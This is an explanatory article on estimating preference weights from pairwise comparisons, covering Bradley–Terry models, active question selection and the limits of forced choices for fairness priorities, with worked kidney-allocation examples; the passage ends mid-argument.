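# Forced choices and "cannot decide" answers in learning preference weights from pairwise comparisons

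## How pairwise questions yield preference weights

Learning preference weights from pairwise comparisons is a way to estimate how much a person cares about each of several considerations. The person answers a series of questions, each offering two options, and a statistical model converts the answers into a numerical weight for each consideration. Researchers use the method to build automated systems that decide as a particular person or group would want.

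In a simple example, two patients need the same kidney. Two facts describe each patient: the years of life the patient would gain from the transplant and the number of people who depend on the patient. The researcher rescales both to run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 20 years gained or five dependents. Patient A, who would gain 18 years and has one dependent, becomes (0.9, 0.2). Patient B, who would gain 8 years and has four dependents, becomes (0.4, 0.8). The pairwise question is which patient should get the kidney.

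Real studies use similar questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between fictional kidney patients who differed in decades of life gained, number of child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes.

### Cases, rules and weights

A *case* is one situation that calls for a decision, here one kidney and the patients who could receive it. A *decision rule* is a policy that gives one decision for every possible case. The researcher wants a rule because nobody can ask the person about every future case in advance.

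A *priority* is one consideration by which the person ranks decision rules. "Gain as many years of life as possible" ranks rules by the average number of years that the chosen recipients gain, and "favour patients with dependents" ranks them by the recipients' average number of dependents. A priority's *preference weight* is its relative importance to the person. Weights are never negative and sum to 1. The person in this example has a weight of 0.6 on years and 0.4 on dependents.

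The researcher cannot observe those weights and has to infer them from answers. A *local pairwise comparison* is a question about whether the decision in one case should be y or y'. If the person must pick one of the two, the question is a *forced choice*.

What links weights to answers is a *linear score*, which multiplies each of a patient's features by its weight and adds up the results:

score = 0.6 × years + 0.4 × dependents

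Patient A scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 and patient B scores 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56. Weighting the difference on each feature gives the same gap. A is ahead by 0.5 on years and behind by 0.6 on dependents, so A's score is higher by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that always giving the kidney to the patient with the highest score is the best rule overall by this person's weights. With linear scores, the value of a rule is a sum with one term for each case, and no term depends on the decision in another case. Choosing the highest-scoring patient each time makes every term, and therefore the sum, as large as possible.

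A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of its feature. On the scales above, one extra dependent adds 0.08 to a patient's score and one extra year adds 0.03, so one dependent counts as much as about 2.7 years. Suppose the researcher had let 1 stand for 40 years instead of 20. The same person, with the same opinions about patients, would then have a weight of 0.75 on years and 0.25 on dependents. A larger weight on years than on dependents therefore partly reflects the ranges the researcher picked.

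Linearity is a simplification. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which people used shortcuts to judge kidney patients. Some considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many, and others counted how many features favoured each patient. Someone who uses the first shortcut sees no difference between one dependent and four, and so picks A on years alone. In a linear model, that answer would be evidence for a high weight on years, even though the person saw the patients as equal on dependents.

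### From weights to answers

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. The usual remedy is to let the score difference fix the *probability* of an answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common choice, that probability is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

β sets how noisy the answers are. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, they become more likely to pick the one with the higher score. Flanigan and Si use β = 10 in their simulations. At that value, the difference of 0.06 between A and B gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%, of picking the higher-scoring option. A difference of 0.2 would give 88%, and one of 0.5 more than 99%.

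One way to read the formula is that each option's score receives a random disturbance when the person answers, and the person picks the option with the higher resulting score. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) set out this general model in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two disturbances follows a logistic distribution, and the Thurstone model, also known as Thurstone–Mosteller, if it follows a normal distribution. The two curves have nearly the same shape once β is adjusted (a β of about 6 in the Thurstone model behaves much like 10 in Bradley–Terry), so the choice of model seldom matters much in practice.

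There is good evidence that some noise term is necessary. Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which patients and features appeared. On questions that divided the participants, people departed from their own more frequent answer about 10 to 18% of the time. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less in the larger of the two studies. The formula predicts roughly this pattern if questions that divide people also tend to be close calls for each person. But models fitted to different sessions of one participant gave significantly different predictions. Some of the instability may therefore come from weights that shift from day to day, which Bradley–Terry does not allow for because it treats weights as fixed.

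### From answers to weights

Fitting runs the calculation backwards. Take first a person who answers without any noise, and call the unknown weight on years w, so that the weight on dependents is 1 − w. The answer "A" means that A's score is the higher:

0.5w − 0.6(1 − w) > 0, so 1.1w > 0.6, so w > 0.545

The first answer ruled out a little more than half of the possible weights. A second question offers a choice between patient C = (0.7, 0.0), with 14 years to gain and no dependents, and patient D = (0.3, 0.8), with 6 years to gain and four dependents. A noise-free person with a true weight of 0.6 picks D, which implies 0.4w < 0.8(1 − w), or w < 0.667. Together, the two answers put the weight between 0.545 and 0.667, and more questions with cut-offs inside that range would narrow it further.

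Researchers learn nothing about w from some questions. For example, if one patient has both more years to gain and more dependents, the answer is the same under every set of weights. This is why researchers are interested in active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers.

With noisy answers the hard limits disappear. An answer of "A" makes a weight below 0.545 less plausible without excluding it. The standard way to combine such evidence is *maximum likelihood*: for each candidate set of weights, compute the probability that a person with those weights would have given exactly the observed answers, and keep the candidate for which this probability is highest. If the answers are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. For the answers "A over B" and "D over C", with β = 10, the calculation looks like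 this:

| Weight on years | P(A over B) | P(D over C) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The product peaks at a weight of about 0.60, which matches the true value by luck. At weights of 0.5 and 0.7, the product is still about three quarters of its peak, so the two answers are only weak evidence for a weight of 0.60.

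Suppose the researcher then repeats the first question and the person picks B. Without a noise term, no weight would fit both answers. With one, maximum likelihood lowers the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.52. If the person answered the same question 100 times and picked A 65 times, the estimate from that question alone would be 0.60. A noise-free person who always picks A reveals only that w exceeds 0.545. Noise can therefore help the researcher, because how often a noisy person picks A also gives information about the size of the score difference. Using that information requires that the researcher know β or be able to estimate it from other questions, and that the noise have the assumed form.

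In practice β is usually unknown, so the researcher fits one unrestricted coefficient for each feature, then divides each coefficient by the sum of them all to get the weights. For example, coefficients of 6 and 4 sum to 10, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an estimate of 10 for β.

Researchers can also fit a score to each option directly, without any features. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a small illustration. Out of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 pick patient a over patient b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. They write the Bradley–Terry model in its older form, where each patient has a positive strength p and

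P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

This is the same model, with p equal to e^(β × score). With the strength of a set to 1.00, the best fit gives b a strength of 0.57 and c 0.40. The fitted probabilities are 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59, which are close to the observed shares but not equal to them, because two free numbers cannot in general match three observed shares.

When a researcher pools answers from many people, "65%" may mean that 65 people in 100 firmly prefer A, rather than that each person chooses A 65% of the time. The same formula applies in both cases, but β has a different meaning in each.

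### Weight error and regret

How good is a set of learned weights? One measure compares the weights themselves. The *weight error* is the sum of the absolute differences between learned and true weights. If the researcher concludes that the person gives equal weight to years and dependents, the weight error is |0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.2. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when the true weights put everything on some priorities and the learned weights put everything on others. (With only two priorities, that means a complete swap.)

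The other measure, *regret*, compares decisions. It is the value lost, according to the person's true weights, when decisions follow the learned weights. With equal learned weights, patient A scores 0.55 and patient B scores 0.60, so B gets the kidney. With the person's true weights, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.56, so the regret is 0.06.

Most pairs are not as close as that one. Equal weights and the true weights lead to different decisions only when one patient is ahead on years, the other is ahead on dependents, and the lead on dependents is between 1 and 1.5 times the lead on years. If both features of both patients vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in about 6.5% of pairs. The wrong choice also loses little in these pairs, because a decision flips most easily when the two true scores are nearly equal. Averaged over all pairs, a weight error equal to a tenth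 of its maximum therefore produces a regret of only about 1% of the average gap between the higher and lower true scores.

Some cases are worse than the average. Suppose one patient has the full 20 years to gain and no dependents, and another has five dependents and no years to gain. The first scores 0.2 higher under the true weights, but the two tie under equal weights, so the slightest further error towards the second patient would give them the kidney. Flanigan and Si prove that, in general, if the weight error is ε, the regret is at most 2ε. Because features lie between 0 and 1, each option's score is within ε of its true value, so a comparison of two scores can be off by no more than 2ε. Small weight errors therefore guarantee small regret, but regret can also be low when the weights are some way off.

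In their theory, Ge and colleagues also separate predicting a person's choices in new pairs from recovering the weights. For example, a learner who sees only pairs in which one patient is better on both features will predict every one of those choices correctly without knowing anything about the weights.

Freedman and colleagues found something similar in a simulated kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They had asked 289 people to choose between eight patient profiles, which combined age (30 or 70), drinking habits and a history of skin cancer. Each person answered all 28 possible pairs, giving 8,092 comparisons in total. The fitted strengths were very unequal: 1.00 for the top profile, 0.24 for the second and 0.10 for the third. When the researchers replaced these strengths with almost equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998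 and so on), nearly the same proportion of patients of each profile received kidneys, so the results depended mainly on the order of the profiles.

This result applies narrowly, because the exchange used the numbers only to break ties between plans that produced equally many transplants. The sizes of the numbers would have mattered if the exchange had needed to decide whether two patients of one profile outweigh three of another, and Freedman and colleagues declined to use their numbers for that purpose. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) criticise even the use for tie-breaking. They note that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 10, that probability corresponds to a strength ratio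 of 9 but a score difference of only 0.22.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A hospital that only wants good decisions can tolerate a fair amount of error in the weights, but someone who wants to report what a person values, or to compare two people's values, needs more accurate weights.

### Where researchers have used the method

Kidney allocation is the most studied application, and food donation is another. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to recipient organisations. They built a model of each stakeholder's views and had the models vote on where each donation should go. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), there were 18 stakeholders, and the models used eight features, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's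 last donation.

The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to fit the Thurstone model with linear scores. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) later analyzed the same experiment, treating each country as a single voter. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each country's answers by maximum likelihood and obtained 24 weights for each of 137 countries.

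Language model developers use the same idea at a different scale. People compare pairs of responses, and a "reward model" fitted to their choices scores new responses during further training. Ge and colleagues note that developers collect such comparisons to make language models more helpful and less harmful.

### Two assumptions

All of these applications depend on two assumptions: that answers about single cases are sufficient evidence of how the person wants the whole rule to behave, and that people can always choose. Flanigan and Si set out and examine these assumptions. They prove that models which compare one score per option, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, correspond exactly to the situation in which both assumptions hold.

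The linear score implicitly makes the first assumption, that each case contributes its own term and no term depends on any other. Many people's views about fairness do not have that form. Someone who wants patients with dependents and patients without them to each receive a reasonable share of kidneys cannot choose between A and B without knowing or guessing who receives the other kidneys.

The second assumption is built into the forced choice. Compare the original question with a new one about two patients who have the same number of dependents and differ by two years of life gained, say (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4). The score difference is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, the same as for A and B, so the model again predicts 65%. But the patients in the new question are nearly the same, while in the original one patient would gain ten more years of life and the other has three more dependents. A person might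 hesitate over the new question out of indifference and over the original because they feel conflicted. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes a kidney survey in which one group could answer "flip a coin" and the other had to choose a patient. A forced choice records both kinds of hesitation as an ordinary vote for one patient.

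## Choosing questions when every answer must be a choice

Suppose for now that each case stands alone and the person can always pick an option. The researcher still has to decide which pairs to show. Six well-chosen questions can narrow down a weight as much as 200 random ones, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when answers are noisy or the model is wrong.

Researchers use active learning to lower the *query complexity*, the number of questions needed to reach a given accuracy. They usually choose the next question to split the set of weights still possible, reduce the worst loss that could still occur, or maximise the information they expect from the answer.

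### Cutting the set of possible weights

The simplest method treats every answer as certain.

1. Collect all the weights that are consistent with every answer so far. Learning theorists call this set the *version space*.
2. Find the pair of options that splits the set most evenly, so that either answer rules out about half of it.
3. Ask the question and discard the weights that contradict the answer.
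4. Repeat until the remaining weights are close together.

In the kidney example the only unknown is w, the weight on years, so the version space is an interval that starts as 0 to 1. If one patient has three more dependents and the other has more years to gain, the two scores tie at a cut-off value of w, which falls as the second patient's years increase. The researcher can therefore adjust the years to put the cut-off in the middle of the interval. The table follows a person whose true weight is 0.6. Its last column matters only once there is noise.

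| Extra years, against three extra dependents | Cut-off for w | Noise-free answer | Remaining interval | Chance of that answer at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | years | 0.5 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.75 | dependents | 0.5 to 0.75 | 77% |
| 7.2 | 0.625 | dependents | 0.5 to 0.625 | 56% |
| 9.3 | 0.563 | years | 0.563 to 0.625 | 60% |
| 8.2 | 0.594 | years | 0.594 to 0.625 | 52% |
| 7.7 | 0.609 | dependents | 0.594 to 0.609 | 52% |

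Each answer halves the interval, so after k answers its width is 1/2^k. If the researcher guesses the midpoint, w and the weight on dependents are each off by at most half that width, so the total weight error is at most 1/2^k. Reaching a weight error of ε therefore takes about log2(1/ε) questions, which is 7 for an error of 0.01 and 10 for an error of 0.001.

Random pairs are far less efficient. If both features of both patients vary uniformly, one patient is ahead on both features in half of all pairs, and the answers to those pairs give no information about the weights. Most of the other pairs soon become uninformative too, because their cut-offs fall outside the remaining interval. On average, it takes about 200 random pairs to shrink the interval as far as the six questions in the table do.

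### Why noise slows the search

The questions in the table close in on 8 extra years against three extra dependents, the trade at which this person's two scores are equal. As the search narrows, its questions get closer to ties, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that answers to near ties are almost random. At β = 10, the person gives the noise-free answer to the sixth question 52% of the time, and the chance that all six answers match the table is about 5%. A single wrong answer permanently discards the half that contains the true weight.

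One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. The person would have to answer the sixth question about 1,300 times for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the score difference, so halving the difference quadruples it. People also remember their earlier answers, so their repeated answers are not independent evidence.

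A better remedy is to stop discarding weights and use maximum likelihood, which lets later answers outweigh earlier mistakes. Near ties are then still useful. If one patient leads by a on years and the other by b on dependents, the standard statistical measure of what one answer reveals about w (its Fisher information) is

β² × (a + b)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of picking the first patient. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at a tie, and (a + b) is largest when the patients differ as much as possible. The most informative forced choice therefore sets a strong case for one patient against an equally strong case for the other. This is also where a person is most likely to feel conflicted.

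In the example, estimating w with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 145 answers to the best question of this kind, or more than 2,000 answers to random pairs. Choosing the questions still reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of roughly fifteen, but this factor stays the same at higher accuracy, whereas it would keep growing if the answers had no noise.

All of this assumes that people answer hard questions as Bradley–Terry predicts. If conflict makes their answers less reliable than the model predicts, the questions that are most informative in theory may be poor choices. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by constructing questions that are informative and that people can answer confidently.

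### Reducing the worst possible loss

A researcher who only needs a good decision can stop well before the weights are precise. The minimax regret method works towards that goal.

1. Start from the weights that are consistent with the answers so far.
2. For each available option, compute its *maximum regret*: the most that the person could lose, under any of those weights, by getting this option instead of the best one.
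3. Provisionally choose the option with the lowest maximum regret.
4. If that regret is tolerable, stop. Otherwise ask the question that promises to reduce it most, and start again.

In the earlier example, patient A's score is higher than patient B's by 1.1w − 0.6. After the first two answers in the table, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Choosing B could lose up to 0.225 (if w is 0.75), while choosing A could lose at most 0.05 (if w is 0.5). A is therefore the provisional choice, and a hospital that can tolerate a loss of 0.05 needs no more questions.

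To choose the next question, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, recommend asking about the provisional choice and the rival that could beat it by the most. Here that means asking the person to choose between A and B. The person picks A, and the maximum regret falls to zero even though w could still be anywhere between 0.545 and 0.75. The method avoids questions about differences between weights that would not change the decision. That advantage is smaller when the choice is between rules for all future patients, because almost any difference between weights will then matter to some pair.

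The method can also get stuck. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, studied questions that ask whether a person prefers a certain outcome to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Their most cautious rule scores each question by its less helpful answer. Sometimes every question has one answer that would not reduce the maximum regret. The rule then scores every question as worthless and stops, even though the opposite answers would have helped. Weighting the two answers by how likely they are avoids this problem and did best in their experiments.

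Noise is a more serious difficulty. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* that the exact versions of these methods assume consistent answers. After one contradiction, there may be no weights that fit all the answers.

### Bayesian active learning by disagreement

The third method keeps every set of weights as a candidate and assigns each a probability. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues call it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011).

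1. Compute how probable each set of weights is, given the answers so far.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the expected information in the answer with the formula below.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest value.
4. Update the probabilities and repeat.

The formula is

information = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer, given those weights)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the researcher's overall uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the weights, which comes only from noise in the person's answers. The difference is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights.

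For example, suppose that w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and that β = 10. In the original question about A and B, the person picks A with probability 17% if w is 0.4 and 94% if w is 0.8. The overall uncertainty is 0.99 bits, of which noise accounts for 0.48, so the answer is worth 0.51 bits. For the two nearly identical patients from the end of the previous section, (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4), the probabilities of picking the first are 60% and 69%. The overall uncertainty is almost as high, at 0.94 bits, but nearly all of it is noise, and the answer is worth less than 0.01 bits.

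BALD therefore gives high scores to questions on which plausible weights lead to confident but opposite predictions. A rule based only on H(answer) would score these two questions about equally. Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can perform very poorly because they repeatedly choose questions with noisy answers.

The formula also makes the computation easier. Calculating the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights directly would require updating the probabilities of the weights for every possible answer to every candidate question. BALD gets the same quantity using only the predicted chances of the two answers. It looks just one question ahead, because finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable. Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results that this shortcut can come close to the best series.

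*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the formula directly to preference weights and pairwise answers, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses mutual information to choose which two robot movements to show a person. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard criterion, citing earlier evidence that it learns faster than choosing questions to reduce the volume of possible weights, and that it leads to easier questions. However, a review in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) found only two interactive optimisation methods that used active learning. The others asked random questions, showed a diverse selection or always asked about the current best solution.

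### What random pairs can and cannot teach

In the two-feature example, random pairs were slow but eventually worked. Ge and colleagues ask whether the same is true for linear scores with m weights. The answer depends on whether the goal is to predict choices or to estimate the weights.

Without noise, the number of random pairs needed for prediction grows roughly in proportion to m and to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of wrong predictions. With noise, the number can grow exponentially as ε shrinks. The exponential growth is not too worrying, because the proof assumes a source that supplies only near ties, and a wrong prediction about a near tie causes almost no regret. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction becomes manageable again if the pairs are spread out well enough.

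Estimating the weights is different, and noise can help. The table summarises their results, where ε is now the distance between the learned and true weights.

| | No noise | Bradley–Terry noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Can fail, however many pairs there are | Works if the pairs vary in every direction; the number grows with m/ε² |
| Chosen pairs | Works with about m × log(√m/ε) questions | Works, but each question needs many repeats |

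The failure in the top left is the case discussed earlier, where one option is better on every feature. With Bradley–Terry noise, even those pairs can be informative, because the weights affect how often the person chooses the worse option.

A researcher who can choose the pairs does not depend on a helpful source. The noise-free algorithm runs the halving search along one direction at a time. Five weights have four free directions, because they must sum to 1. Eight halvings in each direction are enough for a distance of 0.01, so the whole search takes 32 questions. With noise, the algorithm repeats each question and accepts the majority answer if the majority is clear. If there is no clear majority, the true weights must lie near the cut-off, so the search in that direction can stop.

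Ge and colleagues conclude that under Bradley–Terry noise, choosing the pairs requires far fewer answers than drawing them at random, but their formula does not seem to support this. The number of times each question must be repeated grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are only about ε/√m from the cut-off. At such small distances, p − ½ is proportional to the distance, so each question needs on the order of m/ε² repeats, which is no better than the total for random pairs. The clear theoretical advantages of choosing pairs are that it works without noise and does not depend on which pairs turn up. Under noise, it is more realistic to expect a constant-factor saving, like the factor of fifteen above.

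### Recent work with few questions

Defresne and colleagues test active learning on two problems with too many possible solutions to list. A simulated user wants either a computer configuration or a delivery route that balances five objectives, including duration, fuel consumption and how well the driver knows the roads. The algorithm keeps 25 estimates of the weights and generates thousands of rough solutions in advance. It favours solutions whose scores under the 25 estimates are high on average or vary a lot. It sorts the routes into clusters and takes the two options in each question from different clusters, so that they aren't too similar.

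The new method needed 20 questions to bring regret below 10% on the routing task, while an earlier method, Choice Perceptron, needed 66. On the computer task, they needed 50 and 51. Most of the saving on routes came from the change in how the weights were fitted. When the researchers kept Choice Perceptron's way of choosing questions but used maximum likelihood to refit the weights to all the answers after each question, it needed 25 questions for routes and 47 for computers. Better questions had a clearer effect on regret after 100 questions. With the same fitting method, they reduced it from 1.4% to 0.5% on routes and from 8.6% to 2.2% on computers.

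Choosing computer configurations purely by disagreement raised the number of questions from 50 to 78, so learning the weights quickly is a different task from finding a good solution quickly. Without the clusters, 98% of the route questions compared similar solutions, and the share of "indifferent" answers rose from 0.7% to 8%. Such an answer gives the algorithm no information, and it asks another question.

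Another way to ask each person very few questions is to learn the population's average weights instead of each person's weights. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study a large population in which each person has their own weights, which may be negative. They prove that one random comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average value. If a person answers many random questions, the average difference between the chosen and rejected options points in the direction of that person's weights. Averaging this difference over single answers from many people therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights.

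A researcher who gets only one answer from each person cannot tell how much people disagree. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every question splits the population evenly, whatever those weights are. With two answers from each person, the researcher can see which answers go together, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the full distribution of weights. One question per person is also enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. These results assume the researcher can construct a pair that differs in any desired direction, and the number of people required can be large.

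The benefit of choosing questions is less certain for language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee on the number of human answers that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, whereas earlier guarantees mainly covered the worst case. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of training pairs at equal budgets and finds random selection hard to outperform. Modern models already produce varied and relevant candidate responses, so a clever selection rule may add little.

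### Does active learning suit moral preferences?

Every method so far uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this is risky when people are still working out what they think. They simulated people who weighed between 3 and 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and checked how well the learned weights predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with BALD and with a simpler active method that asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current best fit.

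In one set of simulations, preferences changed once partway through the session. Some simulated people began to care about only one feature, some began to consider more features, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods did better than random questions. With five features, BALD usually regained its lead within 20 questions, even after a complete switch. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods, which had been choosing questions to refine the old weights, often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

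In other simulations, the model itself was wrong. The fitted score was linear, but the simulated person followed a short series of if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or used information that the model lacked. The active methods kept their advantage when the mismatch was small but lost it when the mismatch was large.

The source of the noise mattered more than its presence. When Keswani and colleagues added noise to the score difference, as in the Thurstone model, BALD still beat random questions, in one test after as few as 20 answers. When they instead drew slightly different weights for every question, the active methods had almost no advantage over random questions. A likely reason is that a fixed amount of noise in the score is small relative to large trade-offs, while shifting weights have larger effects in those trade-offs.

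How much this objection matters depends on which simulation most resembles real people. Boerstler and colleagues found that a participant's fitted model changes between sessions, which suggests that weights shift, although new weights for every question would be an extreme case. If weights mostly shift from day to day, active learning could still be efficient within one session, but it would learn only that day's weights. The simulations cannot show which of them is most realistic, and Keswani and colleagues call for experiments that give real participants both actively chosen and random questions.

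They also suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight if the researcher expects them to be unstable, and fitting a wider class of models if the researcher doubts the linear score. Most of these fixes require knowing in advance what is likely to go wrong. A researcher could check for problems by mixing a few random questions in with the chosen ones. If the fitted weights predict the answers to the random questions poorly, the person may have changed their mind or the model may be wrong. Random pairs also remain useful if the researcher later switches to another model, whereas an active method picks pairs to suit the model it started with.

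## Priorities that depend on the whole pattern of decisions

Better questions do not help if a person cares about something that no single case can show, such as whether patients with and without dependents each get a reasonable share of the kidneys.

Voting theorists know this problem from ballots with several questions. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. If she does not know how the pineapple vote will turn out, she has no principled way to vote on ham. A preference on one question is *separable* if it does not depend on the outcomes of the others. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) describes how to test for separability by fixing the other outcomes in every possible way and checking whether the preference changes.

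Flanigan and Si apply the same test to decision rules, using cases instead of ballot questions. They also measure how strong each preference is, which lets them work out what a researcher would learn from the answers.

### Background rules and gaps

A *background rule* is the set of decisions that the person assumes for all cases other than the one in the question. For a given priority and background rule, the *gap* between options y and y' is

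gap = value of the rule with y in this case − value of the rule with y' in this case

Everything outside this case stays the same. A positive gap means that, by this priority, y is the better choice against that background. Flanigan and Si classify priorities by how the gap changes from one background rule to another:

- *Perfectly separable*: the gap is the same under every background rule.
- *Separable*: the size of the gap can change, but its sign cannot.
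- *Inseparable*: the gap is positive under some background rules and negative under others.
- *Perfectly inseparable*: the gap is +δ under exactly half of the background rules and −δ under the other half, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The priorities in the kidney example, dependents and years of life, are separable because each case adds its own term to the value of a rule.

Someone who answers a question about one case usually does not know the background rule. Flanigan and Si assume that, for each priority, the person combines the gaps from all background rules into a single number, such as the average or the largest gap. They require only that the order of the gaps does not affect the result, so that no background rule gets special treatment, and that if all the gaps are equal, the result is that same gap.

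The person then adds up the evidence for each option:

evidence for y = sum over priorities of weight × pooled gap of y over y', counting negative pooled gaps as zero

The evidence for y' uses the gaps of y' over y. *Decisiveness* is the evidence for y minus the evidence for y', and it replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Three kinds of fairness

Many ideas about fairness are inseparable because they compare what happens in different cases. Flanigan and Si give formulas for three of them.

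*Egalitarianism* is the view that nobody should receive too little in the long run:

value = 2 × average benefit to the worst-off recipient

(The 2 only makes the numbers more convenient.)

*Proportionality* is the view that each group should receive a certain share:

value = −(sum over groups of (actual share − target share)²)

*Equal treatment* is the view that a recipient's protected group, such as their race or sex, should make no difference. Take all pairs of cases that are identical except for the protected group of one recipient:

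value = fraction of these pairs in which the rule makes matching decisions

Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable in every question under fairly general conditions: there are at least three recipients, each case offers a good to one of two of them, every possible case sometimes occurs, and people benefit only from goods they receive themselves. This is because, in a question about a and b, the background rule can change which of them the gap favours. If the rule gives a nothing but gives everyone else something, the worst-off person has nothing unless a receives this good, so the gap favours a. If the rule leaves out only b instead, the gap favours b.

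Exceptions occur when each case is a choice between groups of people. For example, if the worst-off person belongs to both groups, they benefit equally from either choice, so their situation gives an egalitarian no reason to prefer either group.

It is less clear how common inseparable priorities are. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* cites research finding that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare payments to families with children. This is only weak reassurance for decision rules, because ballot questions usually concern different things, whereas a rule for allocating kidneys distributes the same good repeatedly, which invites comparisons between the people who receive it and those who do not. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that research on electing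 committees also generally assumes voters' preferences are separable.

### Two people and two goods

The smallest example has two recipients, a and b, and two equally valuable goods. Each good is a separate case, and the rule must give it to one of the two people. There are four possible rules:

| Rule | First good | Second good | Egalitarian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | a | a | 0 |
| ab | a | b | 1 |
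| ba | b | a | 1 |
| bb | b | b | 0 |

Now ask an egalitarian who should get the first good. The gap of a over b depends on who gets the second:

| Background rule | Value if a gets the first good | Value if b gets the first good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| bb | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Half the gaps are +1 and half are −1, and the same is true for the question about the second good, so egalitarianism is perfectly inseparable here. This also holds with more goods. With ten equal goods, for example, the gap is +0.2 under half of the background rules and −0.2 under the other half.

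Equal treatment can have the same structure. Suppose patients a and a' are identical except for their protected group. In one case a competes with b for a kidney, and in the other a' competes with b. Treating them equally means that a and a' both get a kidney or neither does. The gap in the first case is then +1 in favour of a if a' gets a kidney, and −1 if a' does not.

### Why forced answers leave no trace

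Flanigan and Si prove that a perfectly inseparable priority has no detectable effect on forced answers about single cases. In the two-goods example, the argument goes like this:

1. The egalitarian gaps of a over b are +1, +1, −1 and −1.
2. The gaps of b over a have the opposite signs: −1, −1, +1 and +1. These are the same four numbers in a different order.
3. Order makes no difference to pooling, so the pooled gap is the same in both directions. It is 0 both ways if the person takes the average, and 1 both ways if they take the largest gap.
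4. Egalitarianism therefore adds equal amounts to the evidence for a and the evidence for b, and these amounts cancel in the decisiveness.
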